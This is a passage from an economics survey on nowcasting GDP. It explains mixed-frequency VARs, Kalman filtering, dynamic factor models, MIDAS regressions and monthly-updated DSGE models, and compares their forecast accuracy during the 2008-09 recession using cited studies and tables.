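Quarterly GDP is the average of the monthly values rather than their sum because the monthly values are at annual rates. The average is an approximation because the variables are in logarithms. Data for quarterly GDP exist only every third month.

Averaging has a consequence for growth rates, which Mariano and Murasawa worked out. Growth in the fourth quarter is

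⅓ × December + ⅔ × November + October + ⅔ × September + ⅓ × August

where each month stands for GDP growth in that month. If GDP falls by 1 percent in each of October, November and December, fourth-quarter growth is −2.0 percent. If GDP then stays flat from January, first-quarter growth is still −1.0 percent, because the average for the first quarter is below the average for the fourth. A single fall of 3 percent in December would lower growth by 1 point in the fourth quarter and by 2 points in the first. By the same arithmetic, most of the effect of a September shock such as Lehman's failure appears in fourth-quarter growth.

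The Kalman filter fills in the missing values. It is a standard algorithm for estimating something that changes over time and that the data show only in part. For each month it predicts all the variables from the VAR equation, takes the difference between the published figures and the predictions, and then corrects its estimates:

new estimate = prediction + K × (published figure − predicted figure)

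The gain, K, is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the published figure is noisy. If monthly activity has a persistence of 0.9, and an indicator measures it with noise that has the same variance as the monthly shocks to activity, the gain settles at 0.60. The estimate then moves 60 percent of the way from the prediction to the published figure. If a figure is missing, the filter makes no correction for it, which is the same as treating it as infinitely noisy.

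At the end of November, for example, the filter corrects its October estimates with jobs, prices, factory output and financial data. Only interest rates and share prices are available for November, and no data are available for December, so the December estimate is entirely a prediction. Every correction also changes the estimate of monthly GDP, because the VAR links GDP to the other variables. The nowcast is the average of the three monthly GDP estimates. Once the statistical agency publishes GDP for the quarter, a backward pass called the Kalman smoother revises the estimates for all three months.

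The model produces forecasts of all its variables, a probability distribution around them, and a monthly GDP series. Forecasters should treat the monthly series with caution. Schorfheide and Song found that theirs moved only loosely with one that Stock and Watson had built from the components of GDP, and there is no official monthly US figure to show which is more accurate.

The main weakness of a mixed-frequency VAR is the number of coefficients it has to estimate. With eleven variables and six monthly lags, each equation in Schorfheide and Song's model has 66 lag coefficients, compared with 22 in their quarterly VAR. They control this with a Minnesota prior, which pulls each variable towards a random walk, in which next month's value is this month's plus noise. Jansen and colleagues used only two variables at a time and still had to stop at three lags because four gave unstable results.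 A mistake in any equation can also affect the GDP forecast through the other equations.

Eric Ghysels proposed another kind of mixed-frequency VAR, as Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2017) explain. It keeps a quarterly time step and treats an indicator's three monthly values as three separate variables alongside GDP. The model therefore doesn't need unobserved monthly GDP, but it has more variables. Schorfheide and Song's eight monthly and three quarterly series would become 27 variables.

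### Dynamic factor models

A dynamic factor model can handle many more series, because it assumes that a few common factors drive most of their movement. With one factor f, the equations are

indicator i in month t = μᵢ + λᵢ f(t) + εᵢ(t)

f(t) = A f(t−1) + u(t)

Here λᵢ is the indicator's loading on the factor, and εᵢ is the part specific to that indicator. Monthly GDP growth has an equation of the same form, and the weights above, which rise from one-third to one and fall back to one-third, convert it to quarterly growth.

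Bańbura and colleagues apply this to 26 euro-area series with three factors. All the series share one factor, the series on real activity share a second, and prices, money and most other financial series share a third. Apart from means and variances, the model has 81 parameters: 52 loadings, three coefficients for the persistence of the factors and 26 for the persistence of each series' own movements. A VAR of the same series with a single lag would need 676 coefficients.

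Researchers estimate such models in two steps. They first extract the factors and estimate the coefficients from the months for which every series is available, then run the Kalman filter over the whole data set, including the ragged edge, to update the factors. Bańbura and colleagues repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A new figure for any series changes the estimated factors, which in turn change the nowcast of GDP and the forecast of every other series.

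The model treats the series' own movements as unrelated to one another, which cannot be quite true of, say, industrial production and its manufacturing component. In *Nowcasting with daily data*, Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2011) call their model "obviously misspecified" on this and other grounds. They rely on a theoretical result that the estimates remain reliable when there are many series. There may be few at the ragged edge, where only some figures for the latest month are out, and the 2010 paper identifies this as a risk for nowcasting. The 2010 model also keeps its loadings constant, and Bańbura and colleagues warn that this matters for 2008, when the downturn was deep compared with anything in their sample.

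### From a surprise to a revision

The mixed-frequency VAR and the dynamic factor model both forecast the indicators as well as GDP, so a forecaster can calculate the surprise in each release. Bańbura and colleagues show that the resulting change in the nowcast is

revision = Σ bⱼ × (published figure j − the model's forecast of it)

summed over the figures in the release. For a single figure, the weight b is the covariance between the surprise and the error in the GDP nowcast, divided by the variance of the surprise. It is therefore large for indicators whose past surprises went with large errors in the nowcast.

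When two figures arrive together, the formula counts their shared information only once. Suppose two surprises each have a variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.30 with GDP growth. Alone, each would have a weight of 0.30. If their correlation is 0.8, each weight falls to 0.30 / 1.8 = 0.17, so two surprises of −1 point lower the nowcast by 0.33 points instead of 0.60.

Central bank staff can use this breakdown to explain which release moved the nowcast and by how much. Bridge equations and MIDAS regressions don't provide it, because they contain no joint forecast of the indicators. The split between releases depends on their order, since a survey that arrives first leaves less surprise in the production figures that follow. Revisions to older data also change the nowcast, but the formula leaves them out.

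### One update, step by step

Suppose that the nowcast of quarterly growth is 0.30 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.60 points. Industrial production then comes in 2.6 points below the model's forecast. In past data, such surprises have a variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.30 with GDP growth. The update is

weight = 0.30 / 1.0 = 0.30

revision = 0.30 × (−2.6) = −0.78

new nowcast = 0.30 − 0.78 = −0.48

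The release also reduces uncertainty. The variance of the nowcast falls by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the surprise. Here it falls from 0.36 to 0.36 − 0.30² / 1.0 = 0.27, so the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.52.

If growth turns out to be −2.0 percent, close to the US figure for late 2008, the update cuts the error by about a third, from 2.30 points to 1.52. The table shows how unlikely that outcome looked, assuming forecast errors follow a normal distribution.

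| Situation | Nowcast | Standard deviation | Distance to −2.0, in standard deviations | Chance of −2.0 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.8 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Production exactly as forecast | 0.30 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Production 2.6 points below forecast | −0.48 | 0.52 | 2.9 | 1 in 580 |
| The same, if all shocks are three times as large | −0.48 | 1.56 | 1.0 | 1 in 6 |

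After the bad release, the model gives a 1 in 580 chance to an outcome that then occurs. One reason the probability is so low is that the model responds linearly to surprises. The weight on a surprise depends on the model's parameters and on which figures are out, not on its size, so a surprise ten times as large moves the nowcast ten times as far. Production would have to be 7.7 points below forecast to bring the nowcast down to −2.0. If output falls more than proportionally once firms and banks start cutting back together, a linear model will miss the additional fall.

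After the release, the standard deviation falls to 0.52 whether production matches the forecast or misses it by 2.6 points, because its formula doesn't include the surprise in production. A miss that large should happen about once in 200 releases, and a human forecaster might take it as a sign that the model no longer fits.

The variance and covariance also come from past data. Economists disagree about whether 2008 brought larger shocks or changed responses, and the two would harm the update in different ways. If every shock tripled in size, the variance and covariance would both be nine times as large and the weight would stay at 0.30. The nowcast of −0.48 would then be correct, but its standard deviation should be 1.56, so an outcome of −2.0 would not be unusual. If GDP started to move more closely with production and the covariance rose to 0.45, the correct nowcast would be −0.87, and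 the old weight would produce only two-thirds of the necessary revision.

### Early surveys and late production figures

The order in which figures arrive also limits the update. In the euro area, according to Bańbura and colleagues, business and consumer surveys are available by the end of the month they describe, while industrial production figures come out 37 to 40 days after the month ends. October's production figures therefore appear around 7 to 10 December, and December's appear in early February, only a few days before the quarter's GDP figure.

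Surveys come out earlier than production figures but are noisier. If a survey's surprises have the same variance as those in production but half the covariance with growth, 0.15, a surprise of −2.6 points lowers the nowcast by 0.39 points and reduces the standard deviation only from 0.60 to 0.58. In Bańbura and colleagues' tests on 2000–2007, surveys brought the larger gains in accuracy early on but added nothing once production figures for the same months were out. So in the first weeks of a slump, when a large revision would be most useful, the nowcast relies mainly on the data that should get the smaller weights.

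Bańbura and colleagues estimated their model's parameters once and then revised their forecast for the fourth quarter of 2008 every two weeks from July 2008 to January 2009, so only the data changed. The forecast hardly moved until the October surveys arrived at the end of that month, and from then on every update lowered it. If the weights were correct, upward and downward revisions should be about equally likely, and seven downward revisions in a row would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. Bańbura and colleagues chose an extreme quarter, so the run is only weak evidence of a fault, but it is what one would expect if the weights were too small or the model's forecasts returned to normal too quickly.

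### Direct or iterated forecasts?

A mixed-frequency VAR predicts next month, uses that prediction to forecast the month after, and continues until it reaches the target quarter. A MIDAS regression instead forecasts the target directly from the available data. Iterating with the Kalman filter makes the best possible use of the data if the monthly model is correct, but otherwise the model's errors enter the forecast at every step.

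*State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions* (Bai, Ghysels and Wright, 2010) shows that the two approaches can give the same forecast. In the case above, monthly activity has a persistence of 0.9 and the filter's gain is 0.60. When the filter uses only the indicator, each month's figure gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36 times the weight of the month after it. The newest month has about 64 percent of the total weight, the month before it 23 percent and the month before that 8 percent. A MIDAS regression with θ₁ = ln 0.36 and θ₂ = 0 produces the same weights, and so the same forecast, with fewer parameters. In most of the other correctly specified cases in the paper, the two forecasts were almost equally accurate.

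Bai and colleagues then gave the filter a wrong model, which assumed one factor when two drove the artificial economy. Outside extreme cases, such as shocks that almost never fade, MIDAS forecasts were nearly always better than the filter's. The variance of their errors was on average 10 to 20 percent smaller, which lowers RMSFE by about 5 to 11 percent. The test favored MIDAS because its parameters were set to match the true two-factor economy as closely as possible, whereas a forecaster would have to estimate them from a short sample. The forecasts were also for two and four quarters ahead, so the result provides little evidence about nowcasts.

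On US data the advantage mostly disappears. Bai and colleagues forecast GDP growth from 1979 to early 2009 with nine monthly indicators, one at a time. MIDAS was more accurate with the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and with consumer expectations. The Kalman filter was more accurate at every horizon with personal income and manufacturing, and results for the other indicators were mixed. In the revised version of the paper, Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2013) conclude that the two methods give similar forecasts and that the Kalman filter is usually a bit more accurate but takes far more computation.

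Schorfheide and Song reached a similar result when they compared two-variable mixed-frequency VARs with unrestricted MIDAS regressions, using the same eight indicators and the data vintages available at the time. For six of the indicators, the VAR was more accurate at some horizons and no worse at the others. MIDAS was slightly better with consumer prices and the Fed's policy rate. The gap in accuracy was about the same whether the forecast was made at the end of the first, second or third month, so neither method was noticeably better at using new monthly data.

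Accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one approach, and misspecification seems to reduce the accuracy of the iterated forecasts less in practice than in the artificial economy. A forecaster who has to explain each revision needs a joint model, which provides the surprises and weights behind it. A forecaster who doubts the monthly model has some reason to choose a direct regression, and Bańbura and colleagues agree that single equations can be more robust when parameters shift. But the coefficients of a MIDAS regression are also estimated from past quarters, so if the link between production and GDP changes in a crisis, the regression will be wrong until the sample includes enough new quarters.

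## How much did updating within the quarter help in 2008–09?

Late 2008 is the obvious test for the methods in the previous section, because monthly figures collapsed well before the first GDP estimate for the quarter appeared. The cleanest way to measure how much those figures helped is to compare forecasts from two versions of the same model, one with the monthly data and one without.

### Eleven variables, monthly and quarterly

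Schorfheide and Song put the same eleven variables into a mixed-frequency VAR and a quarterly VAR. GDP, fixed investment and government spending are quarterly series. The other eight are monthly: unemployment, hours worked, consumer prices, industrial production, consumer spending, the Fed's policy rate, the Treasury bond yield and share prices. Both models have the same type of prior, but they chose its strength separately for each. They used the real-time test described earlier, forecasting at the end of every month from July 1997 to January 2010 except four in which some vintages were incomplete.

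The mixed-frequency VAR's GDP nowcasts had an RMSFE 15 percent lower than the quarterly VAR's at the end of the first and second months of a quarter, and 27 percent lower at the end of the third. Its RMSFE was 0.57 percentage points of quarterly growth in the first two months and 0.50 in the third, which implies a little under 0.7 for the quarterly VAR throughout.

The monthly path of the previous quarter helps explain the 15 percent gain in the first month, when the only data on the new quarter are interest rates and share prices. The mixed-frequency VAR has that path, while the quarterly VAR has only the average for the quarter. If activity dropped in the last month of the previous quarter, the new quarter starts from a lower level, but the average hides most of the drop.

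The first month of jobs and production data, which arrives in the second month of the quarter, did not improve the GDP nowcast on average, but it reduced the RMSFE of the unemployment nowcast from 0.21 points to 0.15. That error fell to 0.08 in the third month. Unemployment is published monthly, so by the end of the quarter the model has two of the three figures that make up the quarterly average. It has no such partial figures for GDP and has to infer growth from other series.

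The gain faded quickly at longer horizons. Schorfheide and Song's quarterly VAR was about as accurate as their mixed-frequency VAR by three quarters after the current one. Mikosch and Neuwirth (2015) found larger and longer-lasting gains from a mixed-frequency VAR on US real-time data. Its GDP errors were 30 to 50 percent lower than a standard VAR's up to six months ahead and still about 20 percent lower a year ahead. How long the gain lasts seems to depend a good deal on how researchers specify the two models.

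These gains are averages over all forecast origins, and a few quarters may account for much of them. The 27 percent gain comes from 49 nowcasts and amounts to a reduction of about 10.7 in total squared error. Suppose that for the fourth quarter of 2008 the quarterly VAR had nowcast zero growth and the mixed-frequency VAR a fall of 1 percent. With an actual fall of 2 percent, their squared errors would be 4 and 1, and the difference of 3 would be about 28 percent of the total reduction. In Siliverstovs's split by business-cycle phase, recessions provided about 90 percent of one model's gain, which suggests that such concentration is normal.

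### October to December 2008

At the end of both October and December 2008, the quarterly VAR's newest data were for the third quarter. Its nowcast changed only slightly between those dates, as BEA revised the third-quarter figures, and in December it still showed no evidence of a severe downturn.

The mixed-frequency VAR's nowcast of output growth fell sharply over the same weeks, as data for October and November came in. The researchers compared both models with an actual fall in output of about 2 percent on the quarter, which was below both models' 90 percent intervals at the end of October, November and December. About 5 percent of a forecast distribution lies below such an interval, so even on 31 December the mixed-frequency VAR implied a chance of less than 1 in 20 of a fall that deep. Its nowcast distributions for output growth were nonetheless well calibrated across the whole sample.

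The mixed-frequency VAR did better on inflation. Consumer prices fell by about 2 percent in the quarter, and the model's forecast reflected the fall by November, while the quarterly VAR's inflation forecast hardly changed.

Liebermann (2010), in *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP*, collected the daily vintages of 59 US series from October 2000 to June 2010 and ran the dynamic factor model of Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) on the data available each day. The table compares the model's successive forecasts of annualised growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 with those of an autoregression and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The model's forecasts are averaged over all the numbers of factors and lags she considered, so that no version is picked with hindsight. The last column shows errors against BEA's second estimate of −6.4 percent.

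| Forecast made | Autoregression | Factor model | SPF | Factor model's error, compared with the autoregression's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008, SPF deadline | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 16% smaller |
| 30 September | 2.8 | 1.4 | – | 15% smaller |
| November, SPF deadline | 2.4 | 0.4 | −2.9 | 23% smaller |
| 1 December | 2.3 | −1.8 | – | 47% smaller |
| 31 December | 2.3 | −4.1 | – | 74% smaller |
| Day before the first GDP estimate, January 2009 | 1.9 | −5.5 | – | 89% smaller |

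Two weeks after Lehman failed, the factor model still forecast growth of 1.4 percent. The sharp revisions began in the second half of November, after October's figures for retail sales, industrial production and housing starts came out, and continued through December with November's data. By December 31, a month before BEA published its first estimate for the quarter, the model had closed about three-quarters of the gap between the autoregression's forecast and actual growth. Versions whose size Liebermann chose with standard statistical criteria, which a forecaster could have applied at the time, forecast growth of −5.2 to −6.0 percent by then.

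The SPF forecasts fell sooner than the factor model's. SPF members, who had to answer in the second week of November, already expected a fall of 2.9 percent when the factor model was at 0.4. They could react directly to the panic in financial markets. The factor model also included interest rates and credit spreads, but Liebermann updated those only on the last day of each month, and they were only four of its 59 series.

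Liebermann's account makes updating look more useful than Schorfheide and Song's does, partly because the two measure forecasts against different estimates of the fall in output. Liebermann used a fall of 6.4 percent at an annual rate, or about 1.6 percent on the quarter, while Schorfheide and Song used a later vintage of the data with a deeper fall. The factor model's nowcast at the end of December was 2.3 points too high measured against the 6.4 percent fall, but 4.8 points too high against the 8.9 percent fall that BEA had arrived at by July 2011.

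Early figures can also make a good nowcast look bad. For the second quarter of 2008, the growth predictions from the factor model and the SPF were both close to zero. BEA's second estimate was 3.2 percent, but by November 2010 BEA had revised it to 0.6 percent.

### Turning a quarterly DSGE model into a monthly one

VARs and factor models have few ties to economic theory, and many central banks also want forecasts from a DSGE model. These banks may have spent years agreeing on a quarterly model and be reluctant to rebuild it. *Exploiting the monthly data flow in structural forecasting*, by Giannone, Monti and Reichlin, shows how to update such a model during the quarter without changing its parameters.

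A quarterly DSGE model, once solved, has the form

state this quarter = T × state last quarter + shocks

where the state lists the model's underlying variables and T is a matrix. The monthly version needs a matrix that gives T when applied three times, in other words the cube root of T. With a single variable this is simple. If 90 percent of a disturbance survives a quarter, then 96.5 percent survives a month, because 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965 is 0.90.

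With many variables, T can have several cube roots, because different monthly cycles can look identical in data observed only every third month. Giannone and colleagues take the root with the least oscillation, and they found that it also fits the available monthly data best. For some models no cube root exists, usually because the model includes redundant variables, and the modeller has to trim the model first.

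Their model explains nine US series. Consumption, employment, unemployment, the policy rate and a corporate bond spread are available monthly, while GDP, investment and wages are quarterly. The Kalman filter deals with the gaps in the usual way. To use data outside the model, such as industrial production, housing starts and business surveys, they regress each extra indicator on the nine series with quarterly data from 1982:

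extra indicator = constant + Λ × (the model's nine series) + noise

They then apply the same coefficients, Λ, each month. A weak business survey serves as a noisy early reading of GDP before the official figure is published. Once the official figures for the quarter are out, the extra indicators add nothing, and the model gives the same account of the past that the central bank already had.

Giannone and colleagues grouped each quarter's US data releases into 38 sets, so the version of their model with extra indicators changes its nowcast up to 38 times. The plain monthly version changes it nine times, and the quarterly model once, when BEA publishes the previous quarter's GDP. All three share the same parameters, re-estimated once a year, so the differences between them come almost entirely from state updating. The effect of state updating is harder to isolate in Schorfheide and Song's comparison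 because their two VARs have different coefficients.

The table gives the RMSFE of nowcasts of quarterly GDP growth per head from the start of 1995 to mid-2014.

| Nowcast made | Quarterly model | Monthly model | Monthly model with extra indicators | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Friday of the quarter | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Middle of the second month | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| First Friday of the third month | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | – |
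| Last day of the quarter | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | – |

By the last day, monthly data on the model's own series had cut the error by 11 percent, and the extra indicators brought the total reduction to 23 percent. Both gains were significant at the 1 percent level. The total is close to the 27 percent that Schorfheide and Song found with a very different model. Probability forecasts also improved, with the average log score for GDP growth and unemployment together rising from −1.23 for the quarterly model to −0.78 for the version with extra indicators.

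### The gain before and after 2008

Giannone and colleagues conclude that the version with extra indicators would have shown the depth of the recession much sooner, but their own results for the periods before and after 2008 make this less clear. Each cell below gives the RMSFE of forecasts made around the middle of the quarter, when the SPF comes out, first for 1995–2007 and then for 2008–2014.

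| Quarter being forecast | Quarterly model | Monthly model | Monthly model with extra indicators | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.559 / 0.578 | 0.487 / 0.643 | 0.482 / 0.556 | 0.477 / 0.495 |
| One ahead | 0.670 / 0.670 | 0.639 / 0.659 | 0.653 / 0.655 | 0.541 / 0.663 |
| Two ahead | 0.712 / 0.726 | 0.688 / 0.729 | 0.703 / 0.724 | 0.556 / 0.775 |
| Three ahead | 0.709 / 0.778 | 0.693 / 0.790 | 0.705 / 0.790 | 0.549 / 0.855 |
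| Four ahead | 0.687 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.876 | 0.688 / 0.867 | 0.561 / 0.891 |

At mid-quarter, the gain over the quarterly model was smaller in the period containing the crisis than before it, the opposite of what we would expect if updating protected forecasts against a crisis. The monthly model with extra indicators had nowcast errors 14 percent below the quarterly model's before 2008 and only 4 percent below afterwards. The plain monthly model's errors went from 13 percent below the quarterly model's to 11 percent above, as its error rose by about a third and the quarterly model's rose by 3 percent.

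The SPF panel similarly lost its advantage at longer horizons. Before 2008 it beat the quarterly model at every horizon, by about a fifth at two and three quarters ahead. From 2008 it was clearly ahead only for the current quarter and practically level for the next. Two to four quarters ahead, its errors were 4 to 10 percent larger than the quarterly model's, even though the panel had used all the news up to its deadline and the model was updated only once a quarter.

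It is not obvious why the monthly model did so badly. At mid-quarter, the data it has that the quarterly model lacks are mostly recent figures for employment, unemployment, consumption and interest rates. Aastveit and colleagues found that the relationship between GDP and unemployment broke down around 2008. If so, a model that uses the old relationship to estimate GDP from labour-market data would make errors like those in the table, but nobody has tested that explanation on this model.

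The split is also limited evidence because it covers only one point in the quarter, and in the full sample most of the gain came after that point. Only six of the 26 quarters from 2008 to mid-2014 fell in the recession, so losses in the recovery could mask a large gain in those six.

In Liebermann's comparison, by contrast, the factor model's advantage over the autoregression grew when the sample included the recession. At the SPF deadline, the factor model's RMSFE relative to the autoregression's was about 0.85 for the quarters up to the third of 2007, and 0.73 when the sample extended to early 2010. By the end of the quarter, the figures were 0.78 and 0.59. These are square roots of her ratios, which are for mean squared errors. All methods had larger errors with the recession included, but those of the factor model and the SPF grew less than the autoregression's.

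Much of the disagreement about how much updating helped comes from the choice of benchmark. An autoregression forecast very poorly in late 2008, as the first table shows, and almost any model that used monthly data would have beaten it. The quarterly DSGE model was barely less accurate after 2008 than before, so updating had much less room to improve its forecasts. That is a strange result, given how badly other quarterly models did.

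### Revised data and a model built after the crisis

The quarterly DSGE model may look so robust partly because it was tested on revised data. Giannone and colleagues ran a pseudo-real-time test because few of the extra indicators have vintages going back to 1995. BEA's second estimate for the third quarter of 2008 was an annualised fall of 0.5 percent, but by November 2010 BEA had revised this to a fall of 4.1 percent. No forecaster in November 2008 had the revised figure, which shows output shrinking well before Lehman's collapse could have had much effect. A quarterly model that starts from it will therefore forecast a weak fourth quarter.

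Using revised data probably helps the quarterly version most, since that version relies entirely on past quarterly figures, so the true gain from updating in the crisis may have been larger than the split suggests. Revised monthly indicators help the other versions too, however, and the net effect is hard to work out from first principles. Liebermann tested her factor model with both real-time and revised data. When she measured errors against revised GDP, revised data gave smaller errors on average. When she measured them against the early estimate, revised data did better early in the quarter and real-time data did better from the third month.

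The comparison with the SPF is less fair because its panel worked from the early figures. The models' lead over the panel after 2008, in forecasts two to four quarters ahead, is therefore probably overstated.

The model's design also relied on hindsight. The model includes the financial frictions described earlier and uses the corporate bond spread as one of its five monthly series. The researchers chose both when they already knew that credit had mattered in 2008. From January 2009, the model replaces the Fed's policy rate with an estimated "shadow" rate, taken from a 2014 paper, that captures bond purchases. One of the extra indicators, an index of economic policy uncertainty, comes from a 2015 paper.

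All three versions include the frictions and the shadow rate, so this hindsight affects the level of their errors more than the comparison among them. It still affects the comparison somewhat, because only the monthly versions use the spread before the quarter ends, and current financial data removed more than half of the DSGE model's error in Del Negro and Schorfheide's test.

Meyer-Gohde and Shabalina (2022) partly answer both objections in *Estimation and Forecasting Using Mixed-Frequency DSGE Models*. They applied Giannone and colleagues' method to the Smets–Wouters model, which has no financial frictions, and used data vintages. They added information from 114 monthly series, condensed into eight factors. The next table gives the approximate RMSFE of the model's nowcasts of quarterly growth.

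| Period | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Quarterly model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, 2008 Q1 – 2009 Q2 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Expansion, 2010 Q2 – 2019 Q4 | 1.98 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 0.59 |

During the recession, monthly updates cut the quarterly model's error by 8 percent in the first month of the quarter and by 34 percent in the third. So the gain does not depend on frictions or on revised data. But the result covers only six quarters, and the differences were not statistically significant. The parameters also seem to have been estimated on a sample that runs to early 2010, which includes the recession. The nowcasts placed the low point of the recession a quarter too late.

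In the expansion of the 2010s, the same procedure that helped in 2008–09 had errors more than two and a half times the quarterly model's, even in the third month. Meyer-Gohde and Shabalina report that its growth estimates were far too high, which looks like the outdated-mean problem that Clements and Hendry described. They were promoting their own method, so they had no special reason to tune the older one. Their method was more accurate in all three months in the expansion. In the recession it was less accurate in the first month, more accurate in the second and about level in the third. A loss as large as the older method's in the expansion is probably not typical of monthly updating, particularly as Giannone and colleagues' own version shows nothing like it. But explaining the puzzling split in their results would require a loss in expansions large enough to outweigh a gain in six recession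 quarters.

### Recognising a fall and predicting one

All of these gains concern a quarter that was already under way. The nowcast from Liebermann's factor model turned negative between the SPF deadline in November and 1 December 2008. The autoregression's nowcast of the current quarter turned negative only around the end of February 2009, after BEA had published its second estimate for the fourth quarter. Someone who followed the factor model would have known about the slump roughly three months earlier than someone who followed the autoregression, and SPF members knew a few weeks before that.

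None of the forecasters in these comparisons predicted the fall in output. In November 2007, the factor model's forecast of growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 was 2.9 percent. The forecast fell to 2.1 percent in February, 1.7 percent in May and 1.1 percent in August. These revisions were in the right direction, but the August forecast was still 7.5 percentage points above the figure BEA later published.

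The first quarter of 2009 is a better test, because by the end of December the model's nowcast for the fourth quarter was −4.1 percent, which captured most of the collapse. On 31 December the model forecast −1.4 percent for the first quarter, and the SPF had forecast −1.1 percent in November. BEA's second estimate was −5.8 percent. Both forecasts took into account that output was falling fast, but they assumed that most of the shock would pass, and output kept falling at nearly the same rate.

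The average gains were also largest for the current quarter. At the end of a quarter, the factor model's RMSFE was about 41 percent below the autoregression's for that quarter, 17 percent below for the next one and 2 percent below four quarters ahead. In Giannone and colleagues' results for 2008–2014, the monthly versions' errors were within 3 percent of the quarterly model's at every horizon beyond the current quarter, and were sometimes larger.

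Schorfheide and Song tested whether better estimates of the current quarter improve forecasts of later ones by giving their quarterly VAR the Fed staff's nowcasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. The test covered 1997 to 2004, so it is not evidence about the crisis itself. The VAR's error for current-quarter GDP growth matched the Fed's by construction, but its errors for later quarters were about as large as without the nowcasts. For unemployment, which moves more slowly, the nowcasts improved forecasts of later quarters too. Aastveit and colleagues found longer-lasting gains for GDP in a similar exercise after 2009, so a better estimate of the current quarter can help forecast later ones, but not reliably.

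The models' tendency to forecast a return to average growth made them all underestimate the depth of the slump, but it helped them forecast the recovery. Late in 2008, the mixed-frequency VAR and the quarterly VAR, which uses no monthly data, both forecast growth of about 1 percent for the second half of 2009. Schorfheide and Song judge that forecast accurate. Updating within the quarter did not help much in timing the recovery either. In May 2009, the factor model's nowcast for second-quarter growth was −3.7 percent, but output shrank by only 1.0 percent. The nowcast did not reach −1.5 percent, the SPF's May forecast, until the end of June.

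Monthly data did help to show what kind of shock had hit. Giannone and colleagues used a DSGE model, which attributes movements in output to particular shocks, and compared its attribution at each date with the one it gives on data to 2014. The version with extra monthly indicators reached the later attribution a few months before the quarterly model. In that attribution, the fall in output came mainly from a jump in the risk premium and drops in investment efficiency and productivity. When they gave the quarterly model the SPF's nowcasts instead, its GDP forecast was at least as good, but it badly understated the risk premium shock and almost missed the productivity shock, because a GDP growth figure leaves out information contained in the surveys and production data behind it.

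## Does it help to let the model itself change?

In most of the tests so far, new data changed a model's estimate of the current quarter while its equations stayed nearly the same. If a crisis changes how the economy works, a forecaster may do better by letting the model change too. Its coefficients can drift, it can switch between sets of equations, or a combined forecast can shift weight from one model to another. A machine-learning model can also leave the form of the equations open. In calm years, though, this added flexibility may lead a model to adjust to noise as if the economy had changed.

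### Coefficients that drift

A VAR with time-varying parameters lets each coefficient follow a random walk:

β(t) = β(t−1) + χ(t)

Here β(t) lists the coefficients in period t and χ(t) is a small random change. If the changes have zero variance, the model is an ordinary VAR. Otherwise the Kalman filter attributes part of each forecast error to a change in the coefficients, so recent data get more weight than old data.

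In *Real-Time Forecasting Using Mixed-Frequency VARs With Time-Varying Parameters*, Heinrich and Reif (2025) compared eight VARs of US GDP growth, industrial production, consumer prices and unemployment. Each model was either mixed-frequency or quarterly, had fixed or drifting coefficients, and had constant or drifting volatility (the size of the random shocks). They made nowcasts in the middle of each month from 1990 to 2017, using the data vintages available at the time.

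The table gives the RMSFE of the GDP nowcasts relative to that of a quarterly VAR with fixed coefficients and drifting volatility, first for 1990–2017 and then for 2008–2017. The VAR's RMSFE was 0.59 points of quarterly growth for 1990–2017 and 0.66 for 2008–2017.

| Model | Coefficients | Volatility | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly VAR | fixed | constant | 1.03 / 1.01 | 1.03 / 1.02 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
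| Quarterly VAR | drifting | constant | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | fixed | constant | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | drifting | constant | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | fixed | drifting | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | drifting | drifting | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.83 |

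The mixed-frequency VAR with drifting coefficients and constant volatility was the most accurate model in both periods. In the second month of the quarter, its RMSFE was about 0.46 points both in the long period and from 2008, while the benchmark's was higher in the later years. From 2008, the VAR's error was 13 percent smaller with drifting coefficients than with fixed ones.

Adding monthly data helped more than letting the coefficients drift. With fixed coefficients and constant volatility, moving from the quarterly to the mixed-frequency VAR cut the second-month error by 23 percent from 2008 on. Letting the coefficients of the quarterly VAR drift cut it by only 4 percent. The mixed-frequency VAR was no better at nowcasting GDP when both its coefficients and its volatility could drift than when both were fixed.

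These results don't show that drifting coefficients helped in the crisis itself. Only six of the roughly 40 quarters from 2008 to 2017 fell in the recession, and Heinrich and Reif do not report GDP errors separately for it. Their detailed look at late 2008 covers inflation and unemployment, not GDP. In October 2008, all four mixed-frequency models forecast fourth-quarter inflation of about 0.5 percent, roughly three points too high. By December, the November and December data had brought their errors close to zero, whether or not the coefficients could drift.

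Of the four models, only the one with both drifting coefficients and drifting volatility predicted that inflation would recover. The other three predicted falling prices over the whole horizon. Only the models with drifting coefficients predicted a long period of high unemployment, but actual unemployment in the first three quarters of 2009 was still outside their 90 percent intervals. The gains from allowing drift fit the evidence that the link between GDP and unemployment broke down around 2008.

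Drifting coefficients also improved GDP forecasts for later quarters. From 2008, the quarterly VAR with drifting coefficients and volatility had a relative RMSFE of 0.94 one quarter ahead and 0.86 three quarters ahead. The mixed-frequency version had 0.94 and 0.89, so monthly data added nothing at these horizons. The gain may come from the drifting intercept, which can adjust to the lower trend growth of the 2010s.

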